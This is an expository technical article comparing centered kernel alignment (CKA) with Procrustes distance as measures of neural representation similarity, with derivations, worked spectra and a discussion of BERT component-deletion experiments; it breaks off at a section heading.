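# When CKA overstates the similarity of neural representations, and how Procrustes distance compares

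## What CKA and Procrustes distance measure

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance measure how similar the internal activity of two neural networks is. Each layer of a network represents an input, such as an image or a sentence, as a list of numbers called the activations of its neurons. Both measures compare the activations of two layers on the same set of inputs. CKA gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, while Procrustes distance is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The two often lead to the same conclusion, but they disagree on layers where a few directions of activity are much larger than the rest. On those layers, CKA can stay close to 1 even when much of the activity has changed.

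Researchers make such comparisons for several reasons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA to investigate whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar things, whether the layers of one architecture correspond to those of another, and whether one architecture learns similar things from different data. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) compares all 435 pairs of language models trained from 30 random seeds, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 different language models. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares the layers of a single model with one another and finds that the pattern hardly varies between three seeds. *VLA-Trace* (2026) matches the layers of two checkpoints, which are saved stages of training, to see how much training has changed a robot-control model.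 Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, keep the model fixed and change only the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. All of these papers use CKA, so a flaw in the score would affect a good deal of current research.

### From activations to a spectrum

Recording one layer's activations for n inputs gives a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Subtracting each column's mean removes any constant offset, and the centred matrix X is the layer's representation. A second layer, from the same network or another, gives a matrix Y with rows for the same n inputs and possibly a different number of columns.

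The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose that in one network the first neuron responds to cats and the second to dogs, and that in another network the order is reversed. The two layers hold the same information, but their matrices differ in every column. The raw distance between X and Y, found by subtracting one matrix from the other, therefore means little even when both have the same width, as Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*.

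A usable measure therefore has to disregard at least the order of the neurons. Kornblith and colleagues argued that it should disregard any rotation or reflection of the activation space. A rotation mixes the neurons but preserves every distance and angle between inputs. They also argued that if the random starting weights favour no direction, training on rotated activations produces the same distribution of training runs as training on the originals, so the particular rotation a network ends up with is an accident. But a rotation would destroy information in word representations whose axes have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Hidden layers seldom have such axes, so disregarding rotations seems reasonable for them.

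CKA and Procrustes distance both ignore rotation, so the natural units for describing a representation are its principal components rather than single neurons. The first principal component is the direction in activation space along which the inputs vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance along component i is its eigenvalue λᵢ, and the list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Rotating a representation does not change its spectrum.

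Take a representation with four components that carry 90, 5, 3 and 2 per cent of the variance. (The same example will return in later sections.) It has four dimensions by count, though the first holds nearly everything. The participation ratio puts a number on this:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a "softer" version of a matrix's rank, its number of independent dimensions. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly n. If one of the n shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n. In the example, the eigenvalues sum to 1 and their squares sum to 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0009 + 0.0004 = 0.8138, so the ratio is 1/0.8138, or about 1.2, which is barely more than one dimension. The other three components hold only a tenth of the variance, but that tenth may include something the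 network needs.

### Linear CKA

CKA avoids the problem of matching neurons by comparing inputs instead. For each pair of inputs, take the inner product of their two rows in X, which is large and positive when the layer responds to both in a similar way. These products fill an n-by-n table, XXᵀ, the kernel matrix. The table for the second layer, YYᵀ, has the same size however many neurons that layer has, and no rotation changes either of them. Linear CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

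CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XXᵀ‖_F ‖YYᵀ‖_F)

‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm of a matrix A, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of A's squared singular values, which measure how strongly A acts along each of its independent directions. The numerator contains XᵀY, a neuron-by-neuron matrix, because the inner product of the two kernel matrices equals the sum of the squared inner products between every column of X and every column of Y. "Linear" means that the kernel is the plain inner product. Other kernels are possible, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with them in most experiments and made the linear version their default.

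Neuroscientists had long used a method very similar to CKA, called representational similarity analysis, which compares tables of distances between responses. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that the two methods are equivalent if the analysis uses squared Euclidean distances, centres its tables and compares them by cosine similarity. The paper illustrates the benefit of centring with two sets of responses to three stimuli that are as dissimilar as possible. CKA is 0, but the uncentred version of the older method gives about 1/3.

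### Procrustes distance and normalized Bures similarity

Procrustes distance starts from the neurons after all. It rotates or reflects one representation onto the other as well as possible and measures the distance that is left. First scale both matrices to unit size, so that ‖X‖_F = ‖Y‖_F = 1, and if one has fewer columns, add columns of zeros. Then look for the rotation or reflection Q that makes ‖X − YQ‖_F smallest. Expanding the square gives

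‖X − YQ‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2·tr(XᵀYQ)

The first two terms are 1 each, whatever Q is. Only the last term can change; it contains the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of XᵀYQ, which is the total overlap between X and the rotated Y. By a classical theorem the largest overlap that any Q can achieve is the nuclear norm ‖XᵀY‖_*, the plain sum of the singular values. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices, for cases where they are not already 1, gives the normalized Bures similarity (NBS):

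NBS(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F)

The squared Procrustes distance between unit-size representations is then 2 − 2·NBS. Other researchers had defined NBS through the kernel matrices, without any rotation, and Harvey and colleagues proved that it is the cosine of the angle between X and Y after the best rotation. CKA is also a cosine, but between two tables of inner products rather than between the representations themselves.

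Papers differ in what they call the Procrustes distance. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports the squared distance, which ranges from 0 to 2, while the unsquared distance ranges from 0 to √2, about 1.41. Some authors skip the scaling to unit size, which makes the distance depend on the overall size of the activations (*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, 2023).

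A third form is the angular score, 1 − (2/π)·arccos(s), which turns a similarity s into an angle and rescales it so that 1 again means identical. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, use it for both CKA and NBS. The conversion makes more difference than one might expect:

| Similarity s (CKA or NBS) | Angular score | Squared Procrustes distance, if s is NBS | Procrustes distance, if s is NBS |
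|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The arccosine converts a raw similarity of 0.99 to an angular score of about 0.91. A raw CKA of 0.99 and an angular Procrustes score of 0.91 therefore don't show that Procrustes is the stricter measure, because the arccosine alone explains the gap. A fair comparison is between CKA and NBS, or between the angular scores of both.

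*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that the Procrustes distance and its angular form obey the triangle inequality, so if representation A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. Methods that sort many networks into clusters rely on this property. The arccosine of CKA also has it, although raw CKA does not.

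### Shared invariances, and the contrast with canonical correlation analysis

CKA and the unit-size form of Procrustes distance used here stay the same when someone rotates or reflects a representation, reorders its neurons, multiplies all its activations by one positive number or adds a constant to a neuron's activations. A CKA of 1 therefore means what Usama and Chang call identical relational structure, which is weaker than identical activations. *Unraveling Syntax* points out that a high CKA score also doesn't show which features the two layers share.

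Unlike canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the older standard, both measures change when some directions are stretched more than others. CCA finds a weighted combination of neurons in each layer so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as neurons in the smaller layer. The score is the average of the correlations, or of their squares. Because correlation does not depend on variance, a component with 2 per cent of the variance counts as much as one with 90 per cent.

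Suppose we rescale the four components of the running example so that each carries 25 per cent of the variance, and compare the result with the original. CCA gives 1, because every component still correlates perfectly with its rescaled version. The NBS and CKA both depend on the singular values of XᵀY, which are √(0.90 × 0.25), √(0.05 × 0.25) and so on. Their sum, 0.74, is the NBS. Their squares add up to 0.25, and dividing this by the product of the lengths of the two kernel matrices, 0.90 and 0.50, gives a CKA of 0.55. CKA is lower than the NBS here, so it is not always the more lenient measure. Williams and colleagues describe a family of measures that even out the variances to a chosen degree before aligning the representations. The angular Procrustes distance is at one end of this family and a form of CCA is at the other.

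Harvey and colleagues found two- to threefold differences between CKA and NBS. They also derived bounds, based on the ranks of the matrices, that relate the two scores. These bounds are loose. For two representations with four components each, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees only that NBS is at least about 0.5. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the Procrustes error must be small when CKA is close enough to 1, but a CKA that looks high may still be too far from 1 for the theorem to help much.

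### Why CKA weights components by variance

When Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA, they had two objections to the measures then in use, which were mostly variants of CCA. The first is a theorem about measures that stay the same when any invertible linear map is applied to a representation. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the dataset, some such map turns almost any representation into almost any other, so these measures give every full-rank representation the same score. Convolutional networks can have layers that wide.

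Their other objection was that the size of a direction carries information. Networks trained from different seeds develop similar large components. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions of largest variance, at least in the linear case. Distances between examples, which depend mainly on the large components, have also been useful in practice, for instance in transferring the style of one image to another. A measure that treats all directions alike would give the same score to two networks that match only in their large components as to two that match only in their small ones. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the formulas for CCA and CKA in terms of components to show how each treats size. CCA averages the squared overlaps between the components of X and Y. CKA multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two components, so a component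 that appears in both representations is weighted by the square of its variance. They considered this a merit because they thought components with little variance matter less.

Their main evidence was a matching test. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they picked the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was in the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and the two plain forms of CCA 1.4 and 10.6 per cent. The gap between CKA and CCA closed on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Linear CKA scored between 74 and 96 per cent, depending on where in the layer they took the activations, and the better form of CCA scored between 88 and 95.

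This is a strong case for CKA over CCA in convolutional networks. It has less bearing on Procrustes distance, which Kornblith and colleagues mention only in an appendix. They note there that it uses the nuclear norm where CKA's numerator uses the squared Frobenius norm, but they report no layer-matching result for it. A layer-matching test also depends only on which layer scores highest, so its result would be the same if every score were too high by the same amount. Kornblith and colleagues left open whether other weightings might suit some purposes better.

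### What it means for a score to be too high

A similarity score can be called too high only relative to some reference, and there is no true value of similarity to check a measure against. Kornblith and colleagues called measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem" because it is unclear which aspects of a representation should count. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of similarity measures, attribute the difficulty to the many ways models can differ, such as in accuracy, robustness, the features they use and their training data. A conventional cut-off can't replace that reference, because Cloos and colleagues found no threshold for a good score that held across measures and datasets.

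Ding and colleagues suggest treating a measure like a statistical test. It should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to other changes. Judging this requires a standard, independent of the measure, for which changes matter. Three such standards recur in the evidence on CKA.

The most direct test is to change a representation by a known amount, for example by replacing some of its components with noise. CKA overstates the similarity if it hardly moves when the change is large. The size of the change can be measured in components or in variance. Replacing the last three components of the running example changes three of its four components and a tenth of its variance, so whether CKA overstates the similarity depends a good deal on which measure is used.

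Comparing decodable information avoids this problem. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a representation to test what information can be read from it, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. If the probe's accuracy drops sharply while CKA stays near 1, CKA is too high for anyone who cares about that information. However, this comparison can miss the loss of information that nobody thought to test.

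The last standard is whether the two models' outputs differ. If they clearly differ and the final classification layer cannot account for it, the models' representations must differ at some layer, as the survey by Klabunde and colleagues explains. A difference in outputs can therefore be grounds for calling a high similarity score too high. Matching outputs do not prove that a low score is too low, because models can produce the same outputs from quite different representations.

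## Changing a single principal component

The simplest change of known size is to replace one principal component with noise and leave the rest alone. Cloos and colleagues derived that this lowers NBS by the component's share of the variance and CKA by its share of the squared variances. When the spectrum is uneven, a small component's share of the squared variances is tiny, so CKA barely falls.

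### Replacing a component with noise

The derivation starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a representation as a sum of its components:

X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Component i has direction vᵢ in activation space. The vector uᵢ has one entry per input, which gives that input's position along vᵢ. The uᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the vᵢ. The number σᵢ sets the component's size, and σᵢ² equals the variance λᵢ up to a constant factor that cancels from both scores.

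The modified representation Y replaces the list uₖ with random numbers of the same overall size. Activity along vₖ varies as much as before but is no longer related to the inputs.

Recall that CKA's numerator adds up the squared overlaps between the components of X and Y, each multiplied by the two variances. The overlap here is the inner product of uᵢ from X and uⱼ from Y. An untouched component overlaps perfectly with its own copy and not at all with the others, so it contributes λᵢ². The replaced component contributes almost nothing if the noise is nearly at right angles to all the original lists. The numerator is then Σλ² − λₖ². The denominator is still about Σλ², because the noise has the same variance as the component it replaced. So

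CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλ²

For NBS, the quantity to find is the nuclear norm of XᵀY. Expressed along the directions vᵢ, this matrix has entries σᵢσⱼ times the same overlaps. It is therefore diagonal, with λᵢ in every position except the k-th, which holds zero. Its singular values are those diagonal entries, and NBS adds them up without squaring them. Dividing by ‖X‖_F‖Y‖_F, which equals Σλ, gives

NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σλ

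The formulas assume that the noise is nearly orthogonal to the original lists, an approximation that improves with the number of inputs, n. The squared overlap between a random list and any fixed one averages about 1/n, so a single overlap is negligible once n is in the hundreds. However, the overlaps can add up. In a dataset with 270 rows and 205 components, about three quarters of the noise's squared length lies within the space that the original lists span. This has little effect on the CKA formula, which multiplies each overlap by a variance. For NBS, the overlap can raise the score but never lower it, because filling in a column of zeros never reduces a nuclear norm. The NBS formula therefore gives a lower limit.

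Cloos and colleagues checked both formulas on five sets of recordings from monkeys. Two came from the prefrontal cortex and the frontal eye field while the animals judged the colour or motion of moving dots. The others came from the motor cortex during reaching, the inferior temporal cortex during the viewing of objects, and early visual areas during the viewing of textures. The datasets had between 270 and 3,910 rows and between 141 and 448 columns. In each dataset, the researchers replaced one component at a time and plotted the scores against the variance of the replaced component. CKA followed the predicted quadratic curve and NBS the predicted straight line. This confirms that the approximation works on the spectra of real recordings, but the test does not show whether any of the replaced components mattered to the animal.

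In the running example, the variances are 90, 5, 3 and 2 per cent and Σλ² is 0.8138. The formulas give:

| What noise replaces | CKA | NBS | Angular CKA | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 per cent component | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| The 5 per cent component | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The 3 per cent component | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| The 2 per cent component | 0.9995 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
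| All three small components | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| One of four equal components | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The fifth row is the case from the end of the previous section, which loses three of four components and a tenth of the variance. CKA is 0.995, which is far too high if similarity should match the fraction of components that remain. CKA is also too high, though by less, if similarity should match the fraction of variance that remains, which is about 0.90, the value NBS gives.

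### Where the two scores cross over

The last row of the table shows that the two scores disagree because the spectrum is uneven. With four equal components, each has a quarter of both the variance and the squared variance, so the scores agree exactly.

For an uneven spectrum, comparing the two formulas gives a simple rule. CKA falls less than NBS when λₖ²/Σλ² is smaller than λₖ/Σλ, which rearranges to

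λₖ / Σλ < Σλ² / (Σλ)²

The right-hand side is 1 divided by the participation ratio. CKA is therefore higher than NBS when the replaced component's share of the variance is below this level, and lower when the share is above it. In the running example, the participation ratio is about 1.2 and the level is 81 per cent. Only the first component exceeds that level, and replacing it lowers CKA to 0.005 and NBS to 0.10. Every uneven spectrum has at least one component above the level and one below it, because the level is the variance-weighted average of the components' shares.

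The gap can be much larger when many small components change together. Suppose a representation has one component that carries half the variance and fifty that carry 1 per cent each. If the fifty are replaced with noise, CKA is 0.25/0.255, or 0.98. If the large one is replaced instead, CKA is 0.005/0.255, or 0.02. Both changes replace half the variance, and NBS is 0.50 each time.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved a general inequality that explains this. They scaled both representations to unit size and compared the Procrustes distance with the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two kernel matrices. That second distance is close kin to CKA, though CKA scales the kernels differently. Their result includes the bound

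(Procrustes distance)² ≤ √R × (kernel distance)

where R is the participation ratio of the difference between the two kernel matrices, computed from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A small Procrustes distance always forces a small kernel distance. The reverse holds only if R is small, that is, if the difference is confined to a few dimensions. In the example with fifty-one components, the Procrustes distance is 1 whichever half of the variance goes. Replacing the large component gives R = 2 and a kernel distance of 0.71. Replacing the fifty small ones spreads the difference over 100 dimensions, and the kernel distance is only 0.1. Both cases sit exactly at the limit of the inequality, so it cannot be tightened without further assumptions.

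High CKA is therefore weakest as evidence of similarity when two representations may differ in many low-variance principal components. If a researcher has reason to think they differ along only one or two directions, CKA distance and Procrustes distance constrain each other much more closely.

### A small change of fixed size

Replacing a principal component that explains 90 per cent of the variance is a far bigger change than replacing one that explains 2 per cent, so a larger drop in the score could reflect the size of the change, which component was changed, or both. Making a change of the same size to each component in turn separates these effects. The worked calculation that follows is not a published finding.

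Add noise of squared size δ² along component k, so that

Y = X + δ·w·vₖᵀ

where w is a list of length 1 at right angles to every uᵢ. Because of that, the noise drops out of XᵀY, which is the same as XᵀX. The numerators are what they would be if X were compared with itself: Σλ² for CKA and Σλ for NBS. Only the size of Y changes. The variance of component k grows from λₖ to λₖ + δ², which gives

CKA = 1 / √(1 + (2λₖδ² + δ⁴)/Σλ²) ≈ 1 − λₖδ²/Σλ²

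NBS = 1 / √(1 + δ²/Σλ) ≈ 1 − δ²/(2Σλ)

The approximations hold when δ² is small compared with λₖ. The variance λₖ appears in the formula for CKA but not in the one for NBS. If δ² is 1 per cent of the total variance, the running example gives:

| Component that receives the noise | 1 − CKA | 1 − NBS |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 5 per cent | 0.0007 | 0.005 |
| 3 per cent | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
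| 2 per cent | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

(These figures come from the exact formulas. For the smallest component the δ⁴ term matters a little, since the noise is half as large as the component itself.)

The same amount of noise lowers CKA more than thirty times as much when applied to the largest component as when applied to the smallest. It lowers NBS equally on all four, and in this sense Procrustes distance treats the components evenly. CKA is about twice as sensitive as NBS to noise in the largest component, so it would better suit a user who cares mainly about that component.

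The two calculations are the ends of a range of rotations. If we rotate uₖ towards the noise by an angle φ while keeping its length, the squared size of the change is 2λₖ(1 − cos φ). 1 − NBS equals that squared size divided by 2Σλ at every angle, from a slight turn to a full replacement at 90 degrees. So the linear dependence on variance that Cloos and colleagues found for NBS arises entirely because replacing a larger component is a larger change. CKA has an additional factor of λₖ, so it weights the replacement of a component by its squared variance. Per unit of squared change, CKA still weights components by their variance, while NBS weights them equally.

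A related bound on Procrustes distance holds wherever the noise lies. If Y = X + E for any E, the distance between X and Y before they are scaled to unit size is at most ‖E‖_F, the Frobenius norm of E. Without rotation, the distance is exactly ‖E‖_F, and choosing the best rotation can't increase it.

The even treatment of components depends on the noise being new, meaning that w has nothing in common with the existing lists. Suppose a component is stretched instead, so that σₖ grows by δ, with δ² again 1 per cent of the total variance. NBS then falls by 0.005 for the smallest component but only by 0.0004 for the largest. The fall is smaller for the largest because neither score depends on overall scale, and stretching a component with 90 per cent of the variance is nearly the same as enlarging the whole representation. CKA falls less than NBS in both cases, by 0.0009 for the smallest component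 and 0.0001 for the largest.

### Published bounds and a simulation

Two recent papers prove bounds on how far a small change can lower CKA. Usama and Chang show that for a small perturbation E,

1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖²_F / ‖XᵀX‖_F

plus terms of higher order. The first-order terms cancel, so the drop is at most proportional to the square of the perturbation's size. In the running example the bound is 0.022 for noise with 1 per cent of the variance. The actual drop is half of that on the largest component and about a seventieth of it on the smallest.

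Usama and Chang take the result as support for using CKA to gauge how strongly a system prompt perturbs a layer, but the bound only partly supports this use. A large drop in CKA implies a large perturbation, whereas a small drop may mean either that the perturbation was small or that it fell on small components. The formula can't be used to distinguish these cases because it includes the total size of E but not which components E affects. Comparing drops across prompts or layers is safer if there is independent reason to think the perturbations fall on similar parts of the spectrum.

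*AttnDiff* (2026), which presents a method for tracing whether one language model was derived from another, gives a bound of the same form, 1 − CKA ≤ 2ε², where ε is the relative change in the kernel matrix. Because ε is measured on the kernel, it already gives more weight to changes in high-variance components. In the running example, the same 1 per cent of noise gives an ε of 0.15 on the largest component and 0.025 on the smallest. This weighting helps in tracing descent, because the method is meant to overlook the residual changes left by further training, but it is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know what that training changed. *AttnDiff* reports small values of ε for related models and values near 1 for unrelated ones, which leaves a wide margin between the two groups.

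In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) built synthetic representations whose variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so that the first component has about 61 per cent of the variance. Deleting that component lowered CKA to 0.27, and Procrustes similarity also fell. Deletion leaves a smaller Y than replacement does, so each score becomes the square root of its replacement value. For a long spectrum of this shape, that predicts a CKA of 0.28, close to the measured figure, and an NBS of about 0.63. Raju also added noise only to components outside the group that explains 90 per cent of the variance. Small amounts left CKA above 0.999, but larger amounts lowered it, because enough noise turns small components into large ones.

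### Weighting and scale

Cloos and colleagues plot raw CKA, NBS and angular Procrustes together. For the 5 per cent component of the running example, their values would be 0.997, 0.95 and 0.80 respectively. The difference between CKA and angular Procrustes comes from both the weighting of components and the arccosine, which is unrelated to components.

In their 2023 paper on Bures and shape distances, Harvey and colleagues wrote raw CKA and NBS each as 1 minus half of a squared distance. For NBS, that distance is the Procrustes distance, and for CKA, it is the Euclidean distance between the kernel matrices, each divided by its Frobenius norm. If a small change doubles in size, both distances double, but the drop in each similarity quadruples. Small changes therefore look smaller in the similarities than in the distances. With noise at 1 per cent of the variance, NBS is 0.995, while the Procrustes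 distance is 0.10, which is the size of the noise relative to the representation (√0.01).

The arccosine has the same effect as the square root. Its curve is steepest near a similarity of 1 and flattens towards 0. A fall of 0.01 in NBS lowers the angular score by about 0.007 when NBS is around 0.5, and by roughly 0.045 when it is around 0.99. This is why, in the plots of Cloos and colleagues, angular Procrustes drops quickly when noise replaces a low-variance component and follows a nearly straight line when noise replaces a very high-variance one.

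For a component with a small share p of the variance, the two causes combine neatly:

| Score | Drop when noise replaces the component | Effect on the drop of halving p |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | proportional to p² | falls to a quarter |
| Angular CKA | proportional to p | falls to a half |
| NBS | proportional to p | falls to a half |
| Angular Procrustes | proportional to √p | falls to about 0.7 |

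Going from CKA to NBS halves the exponent, and so does going from a raw score to its angle. That is why angular CKA and NBS look so alike in the first table. (That they agree to two decimals there is an accident of this particular spectrum.)

The weighting and the arccosine both contribute to the gap between 0.997 and 0.80, but their shares depend on which intermediate measure is used. With NBS as the intermediate, the weighting accounts for 0.05 and the arccosine for 0.15. With angular CKA, the shares are reversed. When noise replaces the 5 per cent component, NBS drops about 16 times as far as CKA on the raw scale. On the angular scale, Procrustes drops only four times as far as CKA, because the arccosine reduces the ratio to roughly its square root. Putting both measures on the same scale reduces their disagreement but does not remove it. The squared Procrustes distance can be compared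 directly with 1 − CKA once it is halved.

Of the two causes, only the weighting can change which of two pairs scores as more similar. Taking the arccosine of a score never changes that order. Two of the changes worked out above show the effect of the weighting. One replaces the 5 per cent component with noise, and the other adds noise with 1 per cent of the variance to the largest component. CKA is 0.997 for the replacement and 0.989 for the added noise, so by CKA the replacement is the smaller change. NBS is 0.95 for the replacement and 0.995 for the added noise, so by NBS the replacement is the larger change, and no rescaling of either score can make the two agree.

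## Deleting components from BERT and varying its random seed

The formulas in the previous section show how much each score drops when a component changes, but not whether the component mattered to the network. To test this, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer of the language model BERT, smallest first, and trained a probe on what was left. Measured by CKA, the damage exceeded the ordinary difference between two training runs only after the probe had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance. Procrustes distance reached that threshold after fewer deletions, but still only after most of the components were gone.

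### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues require a measure to be sensitive and specific, two terms from statistical testing. A sensitive measure gives a large distance when a difference affects what the network can do, and a specific measure gives a small distance when it doesn't.

Applying these criteria requires some cases where the right answer is known. Ding and colleagues began with two assumptions. Networks of the same design that differ only in their random seed should count as essentially the same, because their predictions on familiar data agree closely. A representation that has lost enough components to lower a probe's accuracy should count as importantly different. (They later qualified the assumption about seeds, for reasons given below.)

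They compared linear CKA, the squared Procrustes distance and three forms of CCA. The best form of CCA was projection-weighted CCA, which averages the correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

### Two seeds against two layers

The seed test used BERT base, which has 12 layers of 768 neurons. Ding and colleagues took five pairs of models whose pretraining, the general training on large amounts of text before any specific task, started from different seeds. They recorded the models' activations on sentences from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. Then they compared every layer of one model in each pair with every layer of both models.

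Projection-weighted CCA did badly because it put the seventh layers of the two models further apart than the first model's seventh layer and any of its other layers. Changing the seed therefore increased the distance more than moving through half the network. CKA did best, distinguishing the second model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10 of the first, while Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

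This result favours CKA and should be considered alongside the deletion test, because a measure can be very sensitive simply by assigning a large distance to every pair of representations.

### The deletion test

For the deletion test, Ding and colleagues trained a linear probe on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With all components in place, the probe on BERT's last layer was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They then deleted components and measured the distance between the full and reduced layers. They counted a deletion as detectable once this distance exceeded the average distance between networks trained from different seeds.

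| Measure | Share deleted when detectable | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy by then | Accuracy above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% | a sixth |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% | a third |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% | more than half |

(The component counts and the last column follow from the published percentages.)

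CKA is much too high if similarity is judged by decodable information. With up to 97 per cent of its components deleted, a layer is still more similar to the full layer under CKA than two full layers from different seeds are to each other. Yet a sentiment probe works far worse on the damaged layer than on the full one, while probes on the two full layers have nearly the same accuracy.

### Why CKA registers the loss so late

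Let K be the set of components that remain after a deletion, and let Σ_K mean the sum over K. The numerators of the scores are the same as for replacement with noise, Σ_K λ² for CKA and Σ_K λ for NBS. The denominators differ because a deleted component adds nothing to the size of Y.

The kernel matrices of X and Y have sizes √(Σλ²) and √(Σ_K λ²), so

CKA = √(Σ_K λ² / Σλ²)

For NBS, the sizes of X and Y are √(Σλ) and √(Σ_K λ), so

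NBS = √(Σ_K λ / Σλ)

After components are deleted, CKA is the square root of the share of squared variance that remains, and NBS is the square root of the share of variance that remains. These formulas are exact, while those for replacing a component with noise are approximate because the noise can overlap with the original components by chance.

In the running example, with variances of 90, 5, 3 and 2 per cent, deleting from the smallest upwards gives:

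| Components kept | CKA | NBS | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.9998 | 0.990 | 0.02 |
| Two | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.05 |
| One | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.10 |

With only the largest component left, CKA is still 0.998. The squared Procrustes distance stays close to the share of variance deleted, which is 10 per cent in the last row.

Four components are too few to show what happens in a layer as wide as BERT's. Take an invented layer with 768 components whose variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This is not BERT's spectrum, but it has the same number of components and a long tail of small ones. Deleting the shares from the BERT test gives:

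| Share of components deleted | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.9995 | 0.94 |
| 85% | 0.998 | 0.86 |
| 97% | 0.987 | 0.72 |

Deleting 653 of BERT's 768 components lowers CKA by 0.002. Those components hold about a quarter of the variance but less than half a per cent of the squared variance.

Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the same weighting. They consider a slightly more general case, in which two representations have the same components but in different sizes. The squared Procrustes distance between the representations, before scaling to unit size, is then the sum of the squared differences between their singular values.

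CCA, as Ding and colleagues define it, averages correlations over every component of the full representation. Each kept component has a correlation of 1 and each deleted one a correlation of 0, so plain CCA equals the fraction of components kept, or 0.25 when one of four is left. Projection-weighted CCA gives larger components more weight, roughly in proportion to the square root of their variance. If all four components are spread over the neurons to a similar degree, it would be about 0.64 in the running example, far below the NBS of 0.949.

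If the three small components were scaled down to a thousandth of their size instead of deleted, every form of CCA would stay at exactly 1. A linear probe can also undo such scaling by using larger weights. This shared insensitivity to scale probably helps projection-weighted CCA follow probe accuracy when components are deleted completely.

A result in Harvey and colleagues' 2024 paper on decodable information suggests why Procrustes distance should follow probe accuracy better than CKA does. A linear probe is a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The paper showed that the Procrustes distance between two representations sets an upper limit on how far apart their best linear readouts can be. CKA measures how well the best readouts agree on average over a distribution of tasks, so it can stay high even when they agree poorly on one task, such as judging sentiment.

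### How much the threshold proves

The percentages in the deletion test depend on the seeds as well as on the deletion. The further apart a measure places two seeds, the higher the threshold a deletion must exceed to be detected. In the invented layer, if two seeds had an NBS of 0.95, Procrustes distance would detect a deletion once about half of the components were gone. With the same formula for the deleted layer, it would take 75 per cent if the NBS between seeds were 0.90, and 93 per cent if it were 0.80.

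CKA's threshold also depends on how similar the representations are between seeds. In the same layer, a CKA of 0.987 between seeds would put the threshold at 97 per cent, but a CKA of 0.90 would put it at the point where only two of the 768 components remained. The 97 per cent figure therefore applies only to one layer of one model, given that model's variation between seeds.

I don't think this resolves the problem with CKA, because many users compare their results against the seed baseline. Someone who finds a CKA of 0.98 between two models will want to know whether that is high, and two training runs that differ only in seed are a natural reference. CKA is also not unusually sensitive to seeds. In the layer comparison, it distinguished a change of seed from a change of depth better than the other measures did.

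The other reservation is that Procrustes distance, though it does better than CKA in this test, is not sensitive in absolute terms. With 85 per cent of the components deleted, the probe had lost a third of its accuracy above chance. A researcher who relied on Procrustes distance, with seeds as the baseline, would still have missed the drop in accuracy from 80 per cent to just above 70.

### From a threshold to a ranking

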